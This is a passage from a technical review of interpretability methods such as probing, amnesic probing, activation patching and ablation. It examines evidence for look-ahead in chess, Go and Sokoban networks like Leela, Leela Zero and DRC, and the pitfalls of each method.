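Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would most improve the probe's answer with the direction that would most improve the move prediction. The two were almost at right angles in every model. This fits their view that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the activations, but it is weaker evidence than the illegal moves because most pairs of unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. All 24 models share one architecture, and the probes read only the last layer. An earlier layer may use the board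 to work out the candidate moves, in which case the board information in the last layer would be left over from that step.

Leela can use information about the correct line and still play a different 1st move, as in the companion puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues. On these puzzles, probes read the 3rd move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the puzzles that Leela solves. Interventions on this information change the probability of the correct move, so Leela does use it, but the last layers then outweigh it.

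### Labels taken from the agent's own future

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban labels depend on what the agent does later in the episode, and a probe may predict such labels even if the agent has no plan. For example, an agent might always go to the nearest box and push it towards the nearest target. The board and this rule would determine everything the agent does, so a probe that reads which box and target are nearest would predict many of its future pushes, even though the agent has computed only what it needs for its next step.

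*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this idea in language models the breadcrumbs hypothesis, according to which the features that help a model now also happen to predict what comes later. The same explanation could apply to Leela's puzzles, because the filter kept only those in which Leela itself would play the 3rd move. Whatever leads Leela to play the rook move two turns later may already be detectable in its activations without affecting its choice of the knight move.

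In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared agents that plan in different ways. They trained a separate network to predict a Sokoban agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which runs an explicit tree search, accuracy was 40% when the predictor received only the current board and action, and 87% when it also received the sequence of moves that the search had visited most.

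DRC's activations improved the predictions moderately, but so did those of IMPALA, an agent that Chung and colleagues class as non-planning. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. IMPALA's classification as non-planning is also open to doubt, because it is based on how such agents behave and not on an examination of their internals.

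Still, labels about an agent's future aren't always easy to decode. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action DRC would take a given number of steps later, and these beat the raw-observation baseline only slightly. So the fact that agent and box directions describe DRC's own behaviour doesn't fully explain their high probe scores. Those scores also don't show that DRC uses the directions to choose its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found other Sokoban probes with F1 scores above 70% but little causal effect.

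### Withholding concepts from Stockfish

If a concept matters to a network, removing it from the training data should make the network play worse. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this on Stockfish 15.1, which combines search with a small evaluation network. They chose six concepts and trained a separate network for each, discarding every training position in which that concept was present. This removed less than 14% of the data for each concept. They also trained a regular network on all the positions.

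Four of the concepts are material advantages. For example, a side has the bishop pair advantage if it has two bishops and the opponent does not. Another concept is that each side has exactly one bishop and the two bishops move on squares of opposite colours. The last concept, five pawns on dark squares, is deliberately arbitrary and should be irrelevant.

Each restricted network then played 3,000 games against the regular one at each of three search depths, with both networks running inside the full engine. The researchers measured a concept's importance by the loss in Elo, the usual rating scale in chess.

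| Concept withheld | Win rate against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Bishops of opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The loss for the dark-square pawns is not significant, as expected. Pálsson and Björnsson also estimated how much each network valued the different pieces, to check what had changed. The network without the bishop pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the one without the queen advantage valued a queen at about half a pawn less. The one without the knight pair advantage overvalued the second knight. These changes suggest that the training affected the intended knowledge and did not just damage the networks in general.

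They then probed the second layer of each network, using a million positions from human games. On the regular network, probe accuracy was highest for the most important concept and lowest for the dark-square pawns. But accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although withholding the bishop pair lowered Elo more than twice as much as withholding the knight pair. A researcher with only the probe results would have judged the two pairs equally important.

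The study compared three ways of predicting a concept's importance from probe results. The first column below uses probe accuracy on the regular network. The second subtracts the accuracy on the network trained without the concept, and the third instead subtracts the accuracy on an untrained network. The entries are correlations with Elo loss.

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop when the concept is withheld | Gain over an untrained network |
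|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Subtracting the untrained baseline made the correlation slightly worse for all three probes. The drop after withholding gave a much better correlation, and the neural probe gave the best. A linear formula fitted to the other five concepts predicted a concept's Elo loss from the neural probe's drop with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.8 points from the same probe's plain accuracy.

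The drop is informative because it was large for the queen and bishop pair advantages and small for the less important concepts. The knight pair advantage was about as easy to read from the network that had never seen one as from the regular network. The first network's training contained no examples of what this advantage was worth, so the probe must have relied on something else, probably information about the number of pieces, which made the advantage readable as a by-product.

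With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the correlations with plain accuracy does, and the difference between 0.69 and 0.73 means little. Pálsson and Björnsson also warn that discarding positions may remove other valuable knowledge that goes with the concept, in which case some of the Elo loss would come from losing that knowledge. The Elo loss measures what a network gains by learning from positions with the concept, so it doesn't show directly that the regular network uses the information that the probe reads from its second layer.

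### Amnesic probing

Retraining is costly, and it's hard to see how anyone could withhold "the 3rd move" from Leela's training games. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead remove a property from the activations of a finished network. For a yes-or-no property, they start with a linear probe that has the weight vector w, and subtract the part of the activations h that lies along w:

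h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's score w · h̃ is now zero for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish yes from no. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers train a new one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. They then run the rest of the network on the resulting activations and measure how its output changes.

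Removing anything from a network may harm it, so Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of random directions as a comparison. As a further control, they give the property's true value back to the network and retrain the later layers. If performance recovers, they take this as evidence that losing the property caused the damage.

They tested the method on the language model BERT, which identified words with 94% accuracy before any removal. Removing the information about detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing that information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (0.09).

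These figures come from inputs that included the word BERT had to identify. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. How much a property matters therefore depends on the task, even within one network.

As with patching, an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignores the property. The network may have a backup, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Amnesic probing also removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers may be able to recover the rest.

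#### When removal goes wrong

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a linear probe may give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, in which case removing the probe's direction removes the wrong information.

Suppose a chess network stores two numbers, one that is positive if White has the bishop pair and another that is positive if White's king is safe. The two features usually occur together, so positions with both or neither (A and D) are common, and positions with only one (B and C) are rare.

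| Position | Bishop pair | King safe | Activations | After one removal | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | yes | no | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| C | no | yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| D | no | no | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A probe for the bishop pair could use the first number alone, with weights (1, 0), and always be right. The nearest positions would then be 1 away from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A probe with weights (1, 1) is also always right, and every position is at least 1.41 from its boundary. Common training methods tend to produce the probe with the wider margin, which here is the one that also uses king safety.

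Removing this direction erases king safety from A and D, but leaves the bishop pair readable in B and C. If the later layers use only king safety, the network will play worse, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it used the bishop pair. A second probe can still separate B from C, so the procedure continues, and the next removal erases everything.

Restoring the true value of the bishop pair after the first removal would not reveal the mistake, because in A and D the bishop pair indicates whether the king is safe, and retrained layers could use it to make up for what they had lost. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a network might compensate for unrelated damage in this way.

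Kumar and colleagues found failures of concept removal on three text datasets and a synthetic one. As the correlation between the concept and the main task grew, removal destroyed more of the features that the task needed, until the classifier was only guessing. When they started from a classifier that didn't use the concept, removal either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it treats a drop in accuracy after removal as evidence that the model used the concept.

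*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar test to networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles from the activations, but removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. Changing the whole state did much more damage, so the networks depend on their state, but apparently not on the directions the probes found.

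### What probes are good for

A probe is still a good way to find candidates for a causal experiment. Leela's 15 layers produce more than 700,000 residual-stream numbers for a single board, too many to test in every combination. A probe can narrow the search to a particular kind of information and provide a direction along which to change it. Someone who only wants to predict an agent's behaviour may not need the causal experiment. Chung and colleagues' predictions for DRC are useful to the extent that they are accurate, whether or not DRC has a plan.

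Probes can also show when information becomes readable during training. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used them on an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. It also tested the agent on positions that it should handle correctly only if it understands a given concept. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the study found that the agent's search discovered concepts during self-play before its neural network learned to encode them, an order that testing only the finished agent would not have revealed.

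The Hex study also found concepts related to short-term endgame planning in the network's final layers and concepts related to long-term planning in its middle layers. Such results suggest where to intervene, but a network may use information in a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best, so a researcher who intervenes only in that layer could miss an effect. For example, Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases begin from one layer of BERT, but they suspect that the model uses it in earlier layers.

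## Activation patching: where necessary information is stored

Activation patching can test each square at each layer separately. Leela has 64 squares and 15 layers, so a full sweep takes 960 patches per puzzle.

### One patch, step by step

In the example puzzle, White's knight moves to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues patch one square at one layer at a time. To find out whether Leela needs what it has stored at h4 after layer 10, a researcher would take these steps:

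1. Run Leela on the original board and note the probability of the knight move (the clean run).
2. Run Leela on a slightly altered board, where the knight move no longer wins, and save the activations (the corrupted run).
3. Run Leela on the original board again, but stop after layer 10 and replace the 768 numbers for h4 with those saved from the corrupted run. The other 63 squares keep their own numbers.
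4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from this mixture, and note the new probability of the knight move.
5. Compare the log odds of the knight move in steps 1 and 4.

In this puzzle, the altered board differs from the original at h6, where a piece could block the rook's path up the board from h4.

Over all puzzles, this patch lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a fall of 1.88 leaves it with

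p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. The same fall divides the odds by 6.55 whatever the starting point. A move at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which would drop to 1.37 to 1, or 58%, and Leela would still play it.

If the researcher replaced the activations on all 64 squares at once, the remaining layers would receive the same input as in the corrupted run. Leela would then give the moves the same probabilities as on the altered board, apart from differences in which moves are legal. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% on every original board and less than 10% on every altered one, so this replacement would lower the move's log odds by at least 2.2. Patching one square at a time shows which squares hold the information behind that difference at each layer.

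### Choosing the altered board

Patching can only find information that differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that store the language of the sentence. Neither experiment would find a component that does the same thing on both inputs, however important it is.

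If the altered chessboard were very different from the original, many activations would change and patching would reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted small changes that ruin the best move for a reason that shallow heuristics would mostly miss. They found these changes automatically using Little Demon 2, the weak network that had also filtered their puzzles.

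For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred legal candidates by adding one pawn, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. It keeps a candidate only if it passes three tests:

- Leela gives the original best move less than 10% on the altered board. Otherwise there is little difference to trace.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. If it gave the move 10% before, it must still give it at least 8.3%. This removes obvious changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land.
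- The position does not become much better for the player to move. Otherwise the original move might lose its probability only because another move had become excellent, such as taking a queen that now stands undefended.

The program picks the remaining candidate that least changes the weak network's probabilities across all moves. It measures the change by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As with the puzzle filter, the researchers chose the cutoffs by judgement.

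The patches therefore trace differences that strongly affect Leela's output but barely affect the weak network's. Look-ahead would make Leela more sensitive to these differences, but so would a heuristic too complex for the weak network. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, warns that the same model and data can lead to different conclusions depending on what is corrupted, what replaces it and what is measured.

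### Which squares matter in Leela

In the example puzzle, patching has its strongest effect at h6 (the altered square) in the early layers. In the middle layers h4 (the 3rd move's target) becomes important, and in the late layers g6 (the 1st move's target) has the strongest effect. Jenner and colleagues found the same shift on average over the whole dataset.

The beginning and end of this sequence are unsurprising. The two inputs differ only at the altered square, so any later difference must start there. At the end of the network, Leela computes a move's score from the move's starting and landing squares. The middle is the important finding, because nothing in the architecture requires the difference to pass through the square where a piece will land two turns later.

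After layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target lowers the log odds by 1.88 ± 0.04. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two targets, and averaged these maxima. The result was 0.55 ± 0.01. (The margins are two standard errors, so they describe the precision of the averages and not the spread between puzzles.)

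This comparison is demanding because the principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target in advance, whereas the comparison uses whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle. Suppose that in every puzzle one of the 61 other squares, a different one each time, had an effect of 2 and the rest had none. The average effect over all 61 squares would be only 0.03, but the average of the maxima would be 2, so a single important square would show up in the comparison wherever it was. On average, the 3rd move's target has more than three times the effect of the strongest other square, and the gap to a typical square must be larger still.

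The squares the pieces move from seem to matter much less than the squares they move to. This is odd for the first move, since its score depends on both squares. Jenner and colleagues say they don't know why Leela stores information mainly on the target squares.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on their companion puzzles, which Leela gets wrong. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, which faded after layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles because the correct move starts with a lower probability, so its probability can fall less.

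### How the effect depends on the type of puzzle

An average over 22,500 puzzles can hide large differences between them. Jenner and colleagues separately analyzed the 83% of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves share a target square, so that the 2nd move is a capture there, and the remaining 17%. They found similar patterns in both groups but much stronger effects in the larger one. Hypothetical effects of 2.1 in the larger group and 0.8 in the smaller would also average 1.88, and someone who saw only that average would expect more than twice the true effect in a puzzle from the smaller group.

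Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divides the puzzles more finely and extends the analysis to later moves. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering the squares where successive moves land, with a new number for each new square. The example puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn land on the same square and the rook lands on another. If all three moves landed on different squares, it would be a 123.

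The effect of patching a future move's target depends on which of the last three moves up to that point share squares. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares.

| Last three squares | What happens | 3rd move | 5th move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112: strongest | 11223: strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123: intermediate | 11234: moderate |
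| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122: weakest | 11233: barely visible |

The same order appears for the 5th move in puzzles that begin differently. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela handles the 3rd and 5th moves by similar mechanisms, which respond to the pattern of captures rather than to how far ahead the move is. The order is less clear at the 7th move, where the first two patterns have about the same effect. Cruz proposed the rule after seeing these results, so new puzzles would test it better. Some of the groups may also contain little more than 50 puzzles, the minimum for inclusion.

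One possible reason for the weak effect in the third pattern is that recapturing is often the natural reply, so Leela may need less stored information to predict it. Cruz did not test this.

For the 7th move, which is the player's fourth turn, Cruz collected about 2,200 more puzzles. Patching that move's target square has a small effect in most groups of puzzles. In puzzles where every move after the second lands on a new square, a probe for the 7th move does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. But the filter for these puzzles only required Leela to give each of the first three moves at least 50% probability. In some puzzles, Leela might not play the listed 7th move even if the game got that far, which would weaken the average effect regardless of how far ahead Leela can look.

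### The opponent's moves

Patching the 2nd move's target square has no comparable effect when that square differs from the 1st move's target, although Leela would seem to need the opponent's reply as well as its own next move to look ahead along a line of play. Cruz reports the same for the 4th move, and finds that a distinct square for an opponent's move plays no significant direct role in any group of puzzles.

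Cruz's probes, however, predict both players' moves from Leela's activations with high accuracy in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares. Accuracy is generally highest at layer 13. The probes predict the 4th move less accurately than the 5th, although it comes sooner. Some of the accuracy for the 2nd move doesn't depend on what Leela learned about chess, because probes on a random network also do notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. Still, Leela's activations seem to contain a good deal of information about the opponent's replies, and patching gives no evidence that Leela's output depends on it.

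Leela might not need the information that a probe can read, since that information can be a by-product. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. A probe could read whose turn it was perfectly from the model's middle layers, but patching and steering both indicated that this information did not by itself drive the model's move.

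Jenner and colleagues offer two chess-specific versions of this explanation. First, their filtering left puzzles in which the opponent's reply is usually obvious. Second, losing track of the reply might not make the first move look any worse. In the example, Black's best reply is to capture the knight with the pawn. If Leela lost that information and took a weaker reply to be Black's best, the knight move would look at least as good as before, so its log odds would not be expected to fall.

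Redundancy is another possibility, since patching only one of two complete copies might do nothing. Language models also contain backup components, which take over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A partial backup like this would shrink the effect of the opponent's moves but probably not hide it, because a remaining effect of 30% is usually still visible.

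Leela could also spread the information over many squares, each of which contributes a little. Cruz suggests something like this, saying that patching captures direct causal paths but may miss indirect effects distributed across several components. Patching a square does capture its indirect effects, because every later layer computes from the altered numbers, but it can miss information that no single square holds. Patching several squares together would test both this explanation and redundancy.

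The choice of altered board may also explain the missing effect. If Black's best reply to the knight move is the same on both boards, Leela may store the same information about it in both runs. Replacing that information with an identical copy changes nothing, even if Leela depends on it completely. In the example, blocking the rook at h6 need not affect the pawn's capture on g6. A better test of the 2nd move would use an altered board on which the opponent's reply changes, for instance because the capturing pawn is missing. Until someone rules out this explanation, the missing effect is weak evidence that Leela doesn't use information about the opponent's replies.

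### Metrics and the direction of patching

The measured size of an effect also depends on the metric. Jenner and colleagues could have counted how often a patch makes Leela choose a different move. But a fall of 1.88 in log odds takes a move from 90% to 58%. The move would still be Leela's first choice, so the count would leave out a large effect. Changes in probability are also hard to compare because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logarithm of the probability barely changes when the network is nearly certain. It falls by only 0.009 when the probability drops from 99.9% to 99%, while the log odds fall by 2.3.

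Log odds avoid these problems, but a fall in the log odds does not show what happened to the correct move's own score. If l_c is that score and the l_j are the scores of all the legal moves, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = l_c − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j).

The left-hand side falls if the correct move's score falls or a rival's score rises. Cruz saw this in the last layer, where squares unrelated to the principal variation suddenly appeared to matter. They were usually the squares where Leela's preferred move on the altered board would land. Patching such a square brings in support for the rival move, so the square's importance isn't evidence of how Leela found the correct one.

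Using several metrics can reveal such problems. Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments with Leela's value head, a second output that estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. They measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. The pattern across squares was similar, which makes it less likely that the result at the 3rd move's target square depends on a peculiarity of how Leela scores moves. The two results are not fully independent, since both outputs draw on the same 15 layers.

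All of these patches test necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher would run Leela on the altered board and insert the numbers for h4 from the original. If Leela then favoured the knight move again, what it stores at h4 would be enough to restore the choice. The test could easily fail even if h4 matters, because the other 63 squares would still reflect the blocked mate. Success would not prove that Leela works out the rook move at h4, because by layer 10 the numbers for that square already include the results of all the earlier layers' work on the original board, wherever on the board they did it.

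### What the stored information means

The large effect at h4 shows that Leela's output depends on information stored there, and that this information differs between the two boards. Patching does not show what the information is. The list for h4 might record that White's rook will move there, that a rook on h4 would give mate, or just that no piece blocks the squares beyond h4. A piece on h6 would change all three, but the third is a fact about the current board, which a network could store without considering any future move.

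The best reason to prefer an explanation in terms of future moves is that, across thousands of puzzles with different alterations and tactics, patching the square where the 3rd move lands has an unusually large effect on average. However, a square from which a piece can win the game is likely to be important for other reasons too, such as its access to the king. The probe identifies the 3rd move with 92% accuracy, which is further evidence that the activations contain information about that move, but it doesn't prove that the patch disrupts this information.

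Using more altered boards per puzzle would help distinguish these explanations. One altered board could block the rook on its way from d4 to h4, and another could give Black a defence after the rook arrives. If h4 had a large effect in both cases, it would be harder to argue that its list only records which squares are empty. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several kinds of altered input for this reason.

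### Ladders in Go

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) shows that a location in a network can have a large causal effect without playing the role it first appears to play. The study examines how the Go network Leela Zero judges ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones on every turn, and the defender can only extend them in a zigzag across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses them all, unless another of the defender's stones already stands in the path. That stone, called a ladder breaker, can be far from where the ladder starts. A human player can find out whether a ladder works by imagining the moves one by one, so ladders are a natural place to look for search inside a network.

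Leela Zero is a different network from the chess-playing Leela. It has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the 19 by 19 board. Du switched off the external tree search and built 50 pairs of positions, each with a ladder that has a breaker in one position and none in the other. Without a breaker, the network gives the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%. With one, it gives the move 3.4%. (Both figures come from averages of the log probability.)

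Du patched activations from the position with a breaker into the run without one, and measured each effect as a share of the whole difference:

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that reproduces the breaker's full influence scores 100%. Some patches have negative effects, so the others can add up to more than 100%, and the percentages are therefore not shares of a fixed total.

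Du also used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. This showed that the first ten layers have almost no direct effect on the output, but that the first five or so strongly affect what the later layers compute. Du traced this influence to a single channel, number 118. Patching it in the first five layers changes just 1,805 numbers, but had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

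Patching correctly located the necessary difference in channel 118, but it could not show by itself whether the channel stores the fact that the ladder fails. Du tested this by moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board. The network's move probabilities changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 were almost identical, so the channel doesn't depend on there being a ladder. It may respond to something simpler, such as a defending stone in a certain direction, which later layers combine with other information to judge ladders.

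Patching showed that other channels had no causal effect on the network's judgement, even though their activations looked like a ladder being played out when Du plotted them. Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search.

The timing supports this conclusion. Information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, so in one of Du's examples a breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 clearly distinguishes the two positions by layer 4, which leaves the network almost no time to work through the ladder move by move. But the breakers were single stones in the ladder's path, and Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. The result may not extend to harder problems, where heuristics would be less reliable.

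How the network computes channel 118 also remains largely unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form it, but together they account for only about 40% of its effect. The main analysis covers ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found similar early channels for the other three directions.

Du tested one more causal claim by changing the input instead of the activations. The weights of the network's output stage showed that the score for passing a turn depends mostly on numbers stored along the top edge of the board, and to a lesser extent on those in the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that the network would be more likely to pass if a position had attractive moves in that third row. Du compared four rotations of one position, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network was about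 two to three times as likely to pass in the rotation with those moves in the third row as in the other three.

Du's work seems to be the main causal evidence about a Go network's internals. The probes of Tomlin and colleagues show which Go terms can be read from two networks' activations, but not whether the networks use them. An attack on KataGo, another strong Go program, provides behavioural evidence. KataGo loses a large circular group of stones, apparently because it misjudges how close the group is to capture. The attack also works to some extent on Leela Zero. It shows that something goes wrong when these networks assess such groups, but nobody has yet traced the error to particular activations the way Du traced the ladder breaker.

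## Ablation: what happens when a component is removed

Ablation removes a component's contribution and, unlike patching, needs no second board. But later layers still take the component's output as part of their input, so the researcher has to replace it with some value, and the result can depend heavily on that value.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Let A(x) be the component's activation on position x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual replacements for A(x), which suit different questions.

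| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | How does the network play if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | The average of A over many positions | How does it play if the component's output is the same on every position? |
| Resampling ablation | A(x′), for a random other position x′ | How does it play if the component's output comes from an unrelated position? |

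Suppose a component outputs 11 when the player can give mate and 10 otherwise, and that half of all positions contain a mate. The later layers have learned to subtract 10, so they normally work with 0 or 1. Setting the output to zero gives them −10, which never occurs in play, and the network might blunder even where mate is irrelevant. Setting it to its mean, 10.5, gives them 0.5, which also never occurs but is much closer to normal. Resampling, which uses the component's output from a randomly chosen position, always gives them 0 or 1, but the value is wrong half the time and may contradict what other components have computed about the board.

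*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampling ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen positions. If the researcher averaged only over positions with a mate, the replacement would be 11 and the network would still receive the signal for mate. Zeroing also removes information that stays constant across them, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason.

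Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the position, and spoofing is the false or incoherent information that the replacement adds. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant a* that changes the model's output least:

a* = argmin_a E[ loss(output with A set to a, original output) ]

No constant contains information about the particular input, so any damage beyond what a* causes must come from spoofing. In a test on GPT-2 small, a language model that had to complete sentences with the right name, a* did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, 33.0% as much as substituting the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore did not come from losing the information it carried.

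This general damage can produce a false positive, in which a researcher concludes that the network needed particular information when an unusual input had simply disrupted it. Using replacement values closer to normal makes this error less likely. Researchers can also check for it by removing a similar amount from elsewhere, as amnesic probing does with random directions.

### One attention weight in Leela

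Zero has a clearer meaning for an attention weight than for most activations. If the weight from h4 to g6 is zero, the head carries no information from h4 to g6. Weights near zero are also common, because each square's 64 incoming weights add up to 1. Zeroing a large weight without rescaling the others leaves the total below 1, which never happens in normal play, but this disturbs the network far less than zeroing a whole layer.

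Jenner and colleagues first patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights carried information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. In the example puzzle, this is the weight from h4, where the rook gives mate, to g6, where the knight lands. If Leela uses the rook's mate to choose the knight move, it must somehow move information from h4 to g6.

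The researchers then zeroed this one weight, out of about 1.5 million that Leela computes for each board. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than zeroing the single one. Jenner and colleagues checked whether the head instead sends information from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target in these puzzles, but zeroing the corresponding weight had even less effect. L12H12 may do something else in these positions, though patching it also has a much smaller effect here than in the other puzzles.

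Cruz also found that the effect depends on the type of puzzle. Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 matters mainly in the 112 pattern, where the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. Patching the head lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average in these puzzles, while no head has a strong effect in the 122 or 123 patterns. Within the 112 pattern, the weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st matters more when the line ends in checkmate. The example puzzle is a 112 that ends in checkmate, the group where L12H12 is most important.

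In longer puzzles, L12H12 can also carry information back from the 5th move's target, especially when the 3rd, 4th and 5th moves repeat the capture pattern. Another head, L12H17, matters more than L12H12 in some five-move patterns and responds more strongly when there is no checkmate. Cruz's rule about capture patterns has exceptions. In the 12334 pattern, the ablations suggest that L12H12 mainly carries information from the 3rd move's target, rather than the 5th's as the rule predicts.

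Patching two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13, has an effect in some puzzles, but ablating them has little effect. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Cruz patched each head's whole output but ablated only individual weights. The heads may carry necessary information between squares other than the ones where the moves land.

### Piece-movement heads

L12H12 seems to bring information about a later move back to the present one. Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that Leela might use to work out what the later move would achieve. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and found that, of 360 heads, 22 have weights that resemble knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves.

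If the 3rd move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares it would then attack. The researchers blocked this by zeroing every attention weight out of the 3rd move's target square in the heads for the piece that moves, except the weight into the square where that piece starts (d4 in the example). They kept that weight so that Leela could still represent the move itself. For this experiment they used only puzzles whose best line continues after the 3rd move, which excludes the example puzzle.

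In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so not every piece-movement head needs to carry information from the 3rd move's target square. Blocking a random square also had little effect, so cutting weights in these heads is not generally harmful.

The random square is a fairly weak control, because most squares matter little in any one puzzle. Another square where the same piece could move and make a threat would be a better control. The heads probably also have simpler functions, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Blocking the rook heads at h4 removes whatever they carry from that square, which could include facts about the current board as well as the consequences of a future rook move.

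### Stored values in Sokoban

Because DRC is recurrent, a researcher can remove its memory while still giving it the board as input. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state in their Sokoban network and classified 59 as path channels. High activations in these channels mark the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction. Some of the other 37 channels represent the next action or the positions of objects, and the researchers could not identify what the rest represent, if anything.

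If the path channels store a plan, clearing them should make the network solve fewer levels. The researchers set a channel's earlier value to zero and then recomputed the channel from the previous observation alone, while the other channels kept their memory. The channel could therefore still hold what the network can compute in one step, but not what it had built up over several steps. Leaving the channel at zero would also have removed its response to the board and given later computations less familiar values.

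| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4% |
| Non-path channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9% |

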